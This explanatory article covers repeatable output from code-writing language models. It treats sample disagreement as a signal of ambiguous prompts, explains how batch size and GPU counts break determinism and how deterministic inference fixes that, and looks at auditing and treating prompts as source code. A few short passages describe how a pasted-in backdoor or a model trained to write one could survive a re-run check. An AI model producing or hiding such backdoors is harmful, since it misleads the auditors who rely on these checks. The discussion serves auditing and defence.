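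The researchers tested the method with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, the set of small Python problems. On average, it found a disagreement in 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model's programs had errors. Generating more programs per task exposed more of the tasks with errors but took more computation. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of them, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness.

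### When every sample makes the same mistake

The bound works in only one direction. If all ten programs return the same wrong answer, they never disagree, so the estimated incoherence is zero. This happened on the MBPP task with mixed whole numbers, decimals and strings, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread the same way every time. Valentin and colleagues still measured an average error of 19% on MBPP tasks without any disagreement, compared with 30% over all tasks. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a case in which 20 programs agreed with one another and all failed an example given in the prompt.

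Such shared mistakes are common. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. Pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance would explain, especially when the same model wrote both. The overlap grew on edge cases such as the largest allowed input, which is where a reviewer most needs help. When three programs from the same model voted on each answer, reliability improved only 27% as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

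Using several models helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 students independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. In the new version, coding agents from several companies wrote the programs, 48 of which passed the initial screening. When these were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

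Many of these failures had the same cause. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and agents from different companies checked the size of the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. But if several agents made the circle mistake, a reviewer who saw them agree would have had no warning of it.

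### Finding the ambiguous part of a prompt

Disagreement between the programs is more informative than agreement because it comes with an input the reviewer can examine. In the largest-number example, the reviewer learns that the programs split seven to three on an empty list and can ask the user what should happen in that case. The user may want what the three programs do, so the majority doesn't settle the question. The split may also come from a bug in some of the programs even though the task was clear, so the reviewer has to reread the prompt before deciding that it was unclear.

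*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies the idea before anyone writes a program. A model translated each of 64 requirements for a kidney dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations meant the same thing. The solver flagged 12 requirements and, for each disagreement, produced a concrete situation in which the translations differed. For example, two requirements set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which applies at exactly 200. The researchers' system used this feedback to reword the requirements, and the translations of all 64 then agreed. This model now interprets the wording consistently, but someone who knows the machine has to confirm that the chosen interpretation is safe.

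Asking a model whether a requirement is ambiguous works less well. In Yang and colleagues' tests, only about half of the requirements that models called ambiguous actually were. A reviewer would waste a lot of time on the rest, and wouldn't have an input to check the model's claim with.

Checking a prompt this way requires samples that can differ. In the tests of GPT-4o on MBPP, samples disagreed on 54% of the faulty tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and on 81% at a temperature of 1. A team that lowers the temperature to get more repeatable code will therefore see fewer of these warnings. It can avoid the trade-off by using a high temperature while it checks the prompt, then committing and reviewing one program.

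## Pinned seeds and repeatable model output

A team that wants a model to write the same program every time can start by fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the team can only send a seed with the prompt, and the provider controls everything else that affects the result.

### What providers promise

OpenAI has offered a seed setting since 2023. In its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, the company promises a "best effort to sample deterministically" but says it doesn't guarantee determinism. In a companion guide, *Advanced usage*, it calls the outputs "(mostly) deterministic".

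The guide also explains that OpenAI sometimes changes a model's configuration, so a customer can send the same model name and seed as last month and reach a different system. To make such changes visible, OpenAI attached a short code to its responses, the system fingerprint, which represents the configuration of its servers. In its 2023 instructions, OpenAI said it expected the configuration to change a few times a year. It also warned of a small chance that responses would differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched.

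Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, is less optimistic and calls variation under those conditions "not uncommon". In its example, a model writes three stories about how the universe began, all with seed 42. In two of them a tiny point of light suddenly appears, and the two stories differ from the next sentence on.

OpenAI now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, which usually means a company plans to withdraw a feature. It steers new projects towards a newer interface, Responses. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer said they had found no way to set a seed in Responses.

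Anthropic's customers have lost some control too. Anthropic warned in *Method*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Some newer models don't let customers choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company dropped the setting from its Python library in August 2026, and requests that include it can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, tells its users that Claude Opus 4.7 accepts such requests but ignores the setting. A log entry that reads "temperature 0" would then record the setting the customer requested rather than the one the model used.

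### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so if the output still varies, the scores must have varied. The scores vary because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. It can store 1,000 and 1,010 but nothing in between, so when it adds 4 to 1,000 it rounds the answer back down to 1,000. Here is what happens when it adds the numbers 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 in two different ways:

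- From left to right, it adds 4 to 1,000 three times and rounds down each time. The result is 1,000.
- In pairs, it first gets 1,000 + 4 → 1,000 and 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds up. The result is 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the later digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the test produced 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

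Thinking Machines Lab shows that unpredictable timing inside graphics processors (GPUs) is mostly not why the order would change when someone repeats a request to a language model. GPUs do thousands of calculations at once, and many engineers blamed the unpredictable order in which these finish. A GPU routine can add partial results in whatever order they arrive, but the routines that models use to generate text hardly ever do. When the lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, it got bit-for-bit identical results each time.

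The order of addition changes because of other customers' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Fast GPU routines divide the work differently depending on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a routine that adds up rows of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units. If the batch contains one row, the routine splits it between the units to keep both busy, and so adds the numbers in pairs. If the batch contains four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right.

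Suppose a customer's row is 1,000, 4, 4, 4. On the three-digit computer, it would add up to 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one. The other customers' data never mixes with this customer's data. Only the size of the batch affects the total, and no customer can see or control that size. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would compute the same results, so an engineer can truthfully call the server deterministic even though every customer sees its results vary. Calculating with more digits makes the differences smaller, but Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which it didn't eliminate them.

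### From one token to a different program

Most of these differences are too small to change the output. At temperature 0, they change it only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. When the model samples, the seed fixes the draw, but a small change in the scores moves the boundaries between the tokens' stretches of the line. In the customer-service example, the first stretch ended at about 0.637. A draw of 0.70 would still select the same action after such a change, but a draw of almost exactly 0.637 could select either one.

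A program gives this many chances to happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each token has a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, independently of the others. The chance that a text of n tokens comes out identical is then 0.999ⁿ:

| Length in tokens | Chance of an identical text |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Many current models write reasoning before they answer, and those tokens count too. A 200-token program that follows 4,800 tokens of reasoning has the odds shown in the bottom row, although different reasoning can lead to the same program. The customer may not be able to see where the reasoning changed. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, omits its reasoning from the response by default and provides at most a summary.

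Once two answers to the same request differ by one token, they rarely return to the same text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with a small Llama model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, ran them again in batches of changing size, and compared the 512-token answers. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and most then differed again almost immediately.

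Thinking Machines Lab sent a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". This difference is harmless in a biography, but when a model writes code, the same kind of difference can determine whether the program raises an error or returns 0.

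### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by making the GPU routines batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. Each routine has to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In the example with two processing units, the routine would always add in pairs, even when four rows would keep both units busy without any splitting. The company rewrote the three kinds of routine that add up long lists of numbers and repeated the Feynman experiment, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

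The fixed order is slower, because the routine can no longer use the fastest way to divide each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed this on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with one improved routine took 42.

People report such slowdowns as either an increase in running time or a loss of throughput, and the two are easy to confuse. Going from 26 to 42 seconds increases running time by 62%, but reduces throughput by 38%, from about 38 requests per second to 24. In general, if running time grows by a fraction r, throughput falls by r/(1 + r). Doubling the running time, an increase of 100%, therefore cuts throughput by 50%.

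Other developers adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers. The SGLang team adapted Thinking Machines Lab's routines to work with the features that keep a busy server fast. One such feature splits long prompts into chunks wherever there is room, which can change the order in which numbers are added, so the deterministic mode splits them only at fixed points. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

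SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0. The software uses the seed to generate a fixed noise value for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so the same seed always gives the same choice. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which means each token is still chosen with the probability that the temperature formula gives it.

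LMSYS said that the mode was significantly slower and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At first the mode supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and gave repeatable results only on one or two GPUs.

### When the number of GPUs changes

Anyone who repeats a run elsewhere may get different output if they use a different number of GPUs. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers split its weights across several. Each GPU adds up its share of the numbers, and then the GPUs combine their subtotals. Each subtotal covers half the numbers with two GPUs and a quarter with four, so the order of addition changes even if the batch size doesn't.

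*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding neighbouring subtotals in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on until one total is left, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. A single GPU does every round itself. With four GPUs, each does the early rounds for its own quarter of the numbers, and the last two rounds combine their results. The same numbers are added together in the same round either way.

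The researchers gave Qwen3-8B competition mathematics problems with a fixed seed under 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. With ordinary software, all 12 configurations gave different outputs for each of the 30 or so problems in one set. Batch-invariant routines alone reduced the average number of distinct outputs per problem to 7.87, and the tournament pattern reduced it to exactly 1. The method doesn't make outputs identical across different types of GPU, and Zhang and colleagues list GPU type as a separate source of variation.

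### Checking afterwards, or filling up the batch

Batch-invariant routines slow down every request on a server, even those that don't need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching to deterministic mode cut total output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, takes its name from the number that many programmers choose as a seed. It relies on the fact that most GPU routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same. The server can therefore generate tokens quickly and check them afterwards at a fixed size:

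1. The server generates a few dozen tokens the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient, and holds them back from the user.
2. It recomputes all of them in a single pass that always has the same size, so the order of addition never changes.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, and at that position it takes the recomputed token.
4. It discards everything after that position and continues from there.

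Suppose the fast pass has written `return max(numbers)`, but in the recomputation, a comma scores slightly higher than the closing bracket. The server keeps `return max(numbers`, adds the comma and continues generating, perhaps with `default=0`. Every run will arrive at this second version, although it is no better than the first. The server also replaces the intermediate results it stored during the fast pass, because rounding differences in them could affect later tokens.

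Checking is fast because a model can recompute many existing tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. In Gond and colleagues' test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, more than half of the requests needed no correction. When one request in 11 required a repeatable answer, the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

Zhao and colleagues designed CoRun for cases where every request has to be repeatable, such as model evaluation. CoRun processes each new prompt alone and then generates the answers in a batch that always has 256 places. If only 200 requests are active, it fills the other 56 places with dummy tokens. CoRun ties the random draws to the request, not to its place in the batch, so a request can move to another place without changing its answer.

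Zhao and colleagues prove that this works token by token. If two runs of a request are in the same state before a token, the fixed batch size gives them the same scores and the seed gives them the same draw, so they add the same token and end up in the same state again. The experimental check compared 32 prompts on each of three large models, alone and in a batch, for at most eight tokens. Texts often agree for hundreds of tokens before they split, so matching words over eight tokens would prove little. The test was much stricter because it also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly.

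Processing the dummy tokens wastes a lot of work when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant routines once the batch had more than 64 places. Prompts also have to queue, and in one test CoRun spent the first 30 seconds only reading prompts.

When all requests need repeatable answers, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant routines. The choice of model may explain part of this difference. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, LLM-42 discarded 18% of its fast tokens on a model with 8 billion weights and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can send a token to different parts, which changes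 the results by much more than rounding alone. Many of the largest models are of this type, so Gond and colleagues' figures, which come from one small dense model, probably overstate how well LLM-42 would perform on them.

The overheads below are relative to ordinary, non-repeatable inference. Each team measured the figure in one of the two columns, and the formula above gives the other.

| Method and test | Added running time | Lost throughput |
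|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's routines, Qwen3-8B | 62% | 38% |
| SGLang, Qwen3-8B, average measured by LMSYS | 34% | 26% |
| SGLang, Llama 8B, measured by Gond and colleagues | 32–56% | 24–36% |
| Tournament pattern, Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | 22–63% | 18–39% |
| LLM-42, Llama 8B, one request in 11 repeatable | 2% | 2% |
| CoRun, generating one token for each of 32 requests | 68% | 40% |

CoRun appears slow here only because its test was harder. In the same test, batch-invariant routines took more than four times as long as ordinary ones. On large models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines reduced throughput by up to 74%, and CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of those routines. Repeatable output is therefore practical for occasional audits, but a provider would need a strong reason to produce it for all its traffic.

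### What an auditor learns from running the model again

Suppose the largest-number program came from a model whose weights anyone can download, on a server that used one of these methods. The auditor can load the same weights, send the prompt and seed on file, and compare the new program's hash with the old one's. A match confirms that the model produces this code from that prompt and seed.

Regenerating a program and comparing hashes could settle a dispute about where a vulnerability came from. If a developer had added a line by hand and passed it off as the model's work, the regenerated program would lack the line and the hashes would differ.

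Still, a matching re-run is limited evidence of where the code came from. Many models would write `return max(numbers)` for this prompt, so reproducing a program that short doesn't identify which model wrote it. The prompt can also dictate the output. Someone could write a backdoor, paste it into a prompt with an instruction to copy it exactly, and keep the seed on file. The re-run would match, so the auditor has to read the prompt as well as run it.

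Without one of these methods, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. In the Feynman experiment, the most common answer made up 7.8% of the total, so two untampered runs would have matched less than 8% of the time. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a sign of tampering would accuse almost everyone who ran the model honestly. Debian had the same problem with timestamps, which made untampered builds differ.

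An auditor who has the weights could also score the program on file instead of regenerating it, much as LLM-42 checks its own fast tokens. One pass over the prompt and the program gives the model's scores at every position. If the original run used temperature 0, each token on file should have the highest score or be nearly tied for it. Rounding could cause a near-tie, but a line added by hand would probably contain several tokens that scored well below the model's first choice. Zhao and colleagues describe a related method, MarginGate, which uses the gap between the scores to select which tokens need checking on a server. Scoring tolerates small numerical differences, but someone has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a near-tie, which isn't necessary when comparing hashes.

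### What has to stay the same

Zhao and colleagues spell out the conditions under which CoRun guarantees the same output, and the other methods need much the same ones. An auditor who wants an exact match has to have:

- the same weights, since a model with even slightly different weights gives different scores;
- the complete input, including any instructions that the provider or the coding tool added to the user's prompt;
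- the same seed, temperature and other sampling settings;
- the same versions of the software, down to the GPU routines;
- the same type of GPU, and the same number of them unless the software uses something like the tournament pattern;
- for a coding agent, everything the agent read while it worked, such as error messages, search results and web pages.

The last item is easy to overlook. The auditor has to save every tool's results during the original run and feed them back in the same order.

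Customers of a closed model, whose weights the provider keeps private, have nothing like Debian's `.buildinfo` files and archive of old tools. OpenAI's fingerprint could show them that the configuration had changed, but they couldn't use it to restore the old one. Only the provider can re-run the model, so an auditor has to trust the provider's report of the result.

After a few years, a team may not be able to get even the provider's help. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its full name, and requests to it now return an error. Researchers can apply for continued access, but that may not help a company that has to re-examine its own code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a retirement date of 30 November 2026. Software often stays in use much longer than that. A team that expects to repeat a run years later would have to choose a model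 with downloadable weights, save a copy with the software, and hope the same type of GPU is still available.

For closed models, a watermark can provide weaker evidence of origin without a re-run. Anthropic's recent models leave a statistical pattern in their choice of words, and Anthropic is privately testing a detector with eligible organizations, including regulators. But Android Authority reports that the pattern has less room in code, because code often has to be exact. Finding the watermark would suggest that Claude wrote or processed a file, but it wouldn't identify the prompt.

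## Whether a prompt can serve as source code

A team that keeps its code never needs the model to write it again. Some programmers instead propose keeping the prompt, or a longer written specification, and throwing the code away. A model would then regenerate the program whenever someone needed it, as a compiler regenerates a binary.

### Who proposes it, and what they have built

In *The New Code*, a talk at a conference for AI engineers, OpenAI researcher Grove (2025) argued that prompts should be treated as source code. Programmers who work with a model usually keep the code and delete the prompt, which Grove compared to shredding the source and carefully storing the binary, because the prompt records what they wanted and the code reveals only part of it. Grove would keep a detailed specification and have models turn it into programs in whichever languages a team needs. Brooker (2026),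 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, also expects a specification-driven future and thinks the nondeterminism of the translation is not a major problem. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, calls language models compilers.

Many tools now advertise "spec-driven development", but most don't treat the specification as source code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) reserves the term "spec-as-source" for projects in which people edit only the specification, never the code. Tessl, one of the tools Böckeler tried, was experimenting with this approach and could put the comment "GENERATED FROM SPEC - DO NOT EDIT" at the top of a generated file.

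In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) released a software library that contains no code. The library, whenwords, turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". It consists of a specification about 500 lines long, 125 tests and a short prompt, which the user pastes into a coding agent along with the name of a programming language. Claude implemented it correctly at the first attempt in every language Breunig tried. Users then found tests that contradicted the specification's rounding rule. By March, in *the spec driven development triangle*, Breunig called such libraries toys, because nobody had proven them in use.

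CodeSpeak, a tool that its makers released as an early preview, is for larger programs. Its users maintain plain-English files in place of code, as the company explains in *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*. According to CodeSpeak, a build works like this:

1. The developer edits the specification and runs the build command.
2. CodeSpeak checks which specification files have changed since the last successful build. If none has, it generates nothing.
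3. A model changes the code to match the edits.
4. CodeSpeak runs the tests and has the model fix any failures.

In one worked example, CodeSpeak (2026) made a program show more details from saved emails. The developer added 23 lines to the specification and removed 3, and the tool added 221 lines of code and removed 25.

CodeSpeak edits the existing code, whereas a compiler rebuilds the whole binary from source. It also has a command for fixing bugs in the code when the specification is already correct. The specification doesn't record such a fix, so someone who deleted the code and regenerated it could get the bug back. The code therefore remains a source in its own right, even though CodeSpeak was built to replace it.

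Breslav (2026) announced in *What's next for CodeSpeak* that the company was retiring its command-line tool because "people don't want to write specs". Most users had a model write the specification, so it no longer recorded what a person had wanted. The next version will extract requirements from the prompts that users already give their coding agents.

Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that a specification saves much work. Gonzalez's blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) examines Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI invites people to have an agent build their own copy from Symphony's specification, which is one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own code and often reads like code. For instance, it gives a formula for retrying a failed job, which is to wait 10 seconds after the first failure and double the wait each time, up to five minutes. When Gonzalez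 had Claude Code build Symphony in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a simple test job.

Fowler (2026), in *When Does a Specification Become a Program?*, replies that a specification, however detailed, still allows many programs. The retry formula doesn't determine the programming language or the database, and both can change the next time a model generates the code. This is true, but it doesn't answer Gonzalez's point about the labour. Fowler favours regenerating code but concedes that nobody yet seems able to discard arbitrary parts of a substantial production system and regenerate them reliably.

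### Random compilers and predictable models

The usual objection to treating a prompt as source code, raised by Trail of Bits among others, is that compilers are deterministic and models aren't. When Böckeler used Tessl, the same specification produced different code on different runs, even though it covered only a single file. Böckeler could make the code more repeatable by making the specification increasingly specific.

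Vando replies with the example of a compiler that picks registers at random and still produces binaries that do what the source prescribes. Vando also gives the example of a model whose output doesn't vary, a small Llama model that was run twice with a fixed seed and wrote the same one-sentence story about a broken robot both times. Nobody would conclude from this that the model's programs were safe to use without reading them.

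Vando says the real difference is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't". If a Java program does something the 892-page Java Language Specification rules out, somebody can find the bug in the toolchain and fix it. There is no such bug to fix when a model's program does something the user didn't want, because no specification defines what the model should produce from a prompt.

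This explains well why programmers trust compilers. English itself can't be the obstacle, since the Java specification is mostly English prose. Programmers can rely on that specification because it defines its terms and the people who make Java compilers treat it as binding. Even a good specification doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it. Gonzalez points out that most programs that read YAML, a format for configuration files, don't fully conform to its specification, even though the specification is extremely detailed and there is a set of conformance tests.

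Vando goes too far, though, in calling determinism "completely irrelevant", because auditors need it even if people who only run software don't. If a compiler assigned registers at random and developers didn't record its seed, Debian's rebuild check would fail for nearly every program, and an attacker's change would look like another random choice. Semantics gives people a reason to trust a correct compiler's output, while determinism lets an outsider confirm that a particular binary came from that compiler and source.

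Prompts can be given some semantics. photoszzt's *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* describes SYSSPEC, a research system in which a model generates a file system from conditions that must hold before and after each function runs. Like the Dafny specification of the largest number, these conditions can determine whether a program is acceptable, however much the model's output varies. Vando expects that writing prompts this precisely would feel like programming again, and that something other than the model, perhaps Lean, would have to check the result.

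### One more than the largest integer

Trail of Bits used its C-to-Python test to show that a prompt can be ambiguous even when it includes exact source code. The C function and the models' translation both return n + 1, and their results match until n reaches the largest value a C integer can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 on most computers.

| Program | Result for 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| The C function | Undefined: it may wrap round to a negative number, crash or do something else |
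| The models' Python function | 2,147,483,648 |
| The Python function below | −2,147,483,648 |

```python
def increment(n):
    return (n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31
```

This version imitates a C compiler that makes integers wrap round when they overflow. Suppose the original program numbers its messages and stores each number in four bytes. Suppose also that its programmer had inspected the compiled code and knew the count would wrap. After two billion messages, this version keeps working, but the models' version produces a number that doesn't fit in the four bytes.

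A language with semantics can therefore still leave gaps, but C's rules identify this one, so a careful programmer can look it up and avoid it. The writer of a prompt has nowhere to look up what the prompt leaves open. In *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, alpaylan sees underspecification rather than nondeterminism as the main change that models bring. Many different programs can satisfy the same prompt, and the model has to choose one.

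A single test with the largest integer would have caught the change of behaviour, once somebody had decided what the answer should be.

### Changing one word

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same program if someone edits the prompt, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole text. In the customer-service example, a draw of 0.70 made the agent escalate the case. If a synonym in the prompt moved the first boundary from 0.637 to 0.71, the same draw would make the agent look up the order instead.

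In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) measured how much generated programs change when prompts are altered with typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. They sent each prompt to four models five times at temperature 0 and compared the structure of the programs on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). On 22 open-ended tasks that they wrote themselves, such as games and simulations, repeating an unaltered prompt gave a similarity of only about 0.7. Altering a tenth of the prompt brought it below 0.5. Programs for well-known exercises from the website LeetCode varied much less, probably because the models had seen the exercises in training.

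The four models are now old, and the measure doesn't show whether the programs behaved differently. Other studies do find changes in correctness. Paleyes and colleagues cite a case in which repeating the word "it" in a prompt led StarCoder, a coding model, to write incorrect code. Rewording can also help. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) searches for rewordings that turn a model's failures into successes.

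The effect of an edit is easier to predict in source code than in a prompt. Under Python's rules, changing `default=0` to `default=1` in the largest-number program changes the result only for an empty list. Nobody can work out from similar rules how the program will change if "largest" in the prompt becomes "biggest". CodeSpeak reduces the risk of unexpected changes by having the model amend the existing program, which only works if somebody has kept that program.

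### What an auditor loses

Suppose an auditor spends a week reading a program, and the team then regenerates it from the same prompt. The auditor's notes now describe a program that nobody runs, and the old test results don't apply to the new code. The team can easily rerun the tests, but the auditor has to start reading again.

Testing also takes more work when one specification produces many programs. Breunig notes that an edit that fixes whenwords in one language may break it in another, and imagines having to test every edit with 4 coding agents and 20 languages. That makes 80 programs and, at 125 tests each, 10,000 test runs. The database SQLite has 51,445 tests, so testing it the same way would take more than four million runs. Customers who each generate their own copy would also have different bugs, and the supplier would have little chance of reproducing them.

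Old code contains lessons that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Fowler imagines a database query with an odd instruction about which index to use. Someone added it three years ago, after the query became slow on real data, and a model that regenerates the program might reasonably leave it out. Fowler proposes recording the lesson as a requirement that every later version must meet, such as that 95% of these queries finish within 100 milliseconds.

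Trail of Bits describes a case of missing context. A developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, the firm's tool for detecting copied code. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The original function was safe because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization. Running the tests exposed the mistake, and the reviewer could restore the old function because it was still in the repository.

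The most serious loss is the ability to detect tampering. An intruder on the developer's machine, or at the model's provider, could replace the code after the model writes it. The team expects to get a different program when it runs the prompt again, so a mismatch would not make it suspect tampering. Comparing the two programs on tests would miss a backdoor that, like the one in xz, responds only to a secret key. Repeatable inference would expose such a replacement, but not a model that someone had trained to write the backdoor, because that model would write it every time, much as Thompson's compiler did.

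### Nobody can re-run a programmer

Auditors have never been able to regenerate human-written code. A programmer who wrote the same feature again a month later would write it differently, and no auditor expects otherwise. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that programmers have always built on vague descriptions, since they install other people's libraries after reading a short introduction and a few function names, and rarely look at the code.

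Fowler accepts that people also fill gaps in a specification, but thinks agents do it on a different scale. An agent can make thousands of these decisions in seconds, and nobody will look at most of them, whereas a programmer is at least around to explain a decision.

That is a good reason to review generated code carefully, but reviewers don't need to regenerate the code to do so. The losses above come almost entirely from throwing the code away. If a team commits the model's output instead, everyone who reviews, tests or rebuilds it can work on the same files and check that the hashes match.

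A team can keep the prompt as well as the code. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, stores prompts in version control next to the code. Breunig's tool Plumb goes further by recording decisions made during coding in the specification. When a developer commits code, Plumb uses a model to read the changes and the agent's conversations and list the decisions it finds. The commit fails until the developer has reviewed them, and Plumb then adds the approved ones to the specification. Breunig found the tool useful for building Plumb itself but admits that it is otherwise untested.

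### The preferred form for making changes

Whether a prompt counts as source code is also a legal question under free-software licences. The GNU General Public License requires people who distribute a binary to make the source code available, and it defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For a program that a model wrote, that form could be the code or the prompt.

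Debian's developers discussed AI-written contributions in the months before their vote on the subject, and in March 2026 the Linux news site LWN reported that they had chosen not to make a decision. Below the article, readers argued about the licence in a thread called *Preferred form of modification* (2026). One of them, excors, thought the prompt should not count as source code. A coding agent combines several model sessions with web searches, files and remarks from the user, so excors thought handing over its input would be like distributing a picture as a list of brush strokes. Another reader objected that vector graphics work this way and are often better than ordinary image files. A third answered that vector formats have formal definitions, so people can predict what an edit will do, which nobody can do with a prompt.

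The third reader has the better argument, the same one Vando would make about compilers in May. But the licence's test depends on what people actually edit, which in most projects today is the code. In a project whose developers edit only CodeSpeak files, the preferred form would presumably include those files and the code that holds the separate fixes.

Debian voted in August on the eight options listed in its *General Resolution* (2026). The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. It holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit, and encourages but does not require them to disclose AI assistance. Voters preferred it to "none of the above" by 281 to 126, while an outright ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 to 144. Lucas Nussbaum, who also wrote orig-check, proposed that contributors should disclose substantial AI assistance, for example with a `Generated-By:`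 line in the commit. His option lost to the winner by 203 to 148.

None of the eight options would have required contributors to submit their prompts. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that reviewers will continue to work from the diff, the list of changed lines.

### Rebuilding the model as well

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, June 2026) starts from the same licence and reaches a more ambitious conclusion. Copyleft is the rule that people who distribute changed versions of a program must pass on the same freedoms. Hatta argues that it worked because anyone with the source could rebuild the binary. With an AI model, by contrast, even an outsider who has the weights and the training code can't confirm that the code produced the weights.

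Hatta therefore wants reproducible builds for the models themselves. The proposal is aimed at future systems that improve themselves, but much of it could apply to present ones:

- Developers would list every input to training, including the exact data, the settings, the software and the hardware.
- Training would be deterministic or, where that isn't feasible, developers would state how much numerical variation they allow.
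- Independent organizations would retrain the model, or at least run it again, and publish hashes of the results.
- A system that modifies itself would keep a signed log of every modification, in which nobody could alter earlier entries.

Hatta also wants systems to remain reproducible no matter how they modify themselves, but calls this a research target that no existing design has been shown to meet. Cost is a more immediate obstacle, since few organizations could retrain one of the largest models. Hatta would start with small models and let outsiders rebuild only samples of the training run.

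Such a regime, combined with repeatable inference, would let an outsider repeat every step from the training data to the binary, and tampering at any step could show up as a mismatch. This would reverse the auditor's most serious loss. It would not resolve Vando's complaint, because rebuilding a model adds no guarantees about the programs it generates.

### Records to keep in place of regeneration

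Most teams use closed models that nobody outside the provider can rebuild or even re-run exactly. These teams can still keep records when the model writes the code.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the code | The files that reviewers read are the files the team built | Who or what wrote them, and whether they work |
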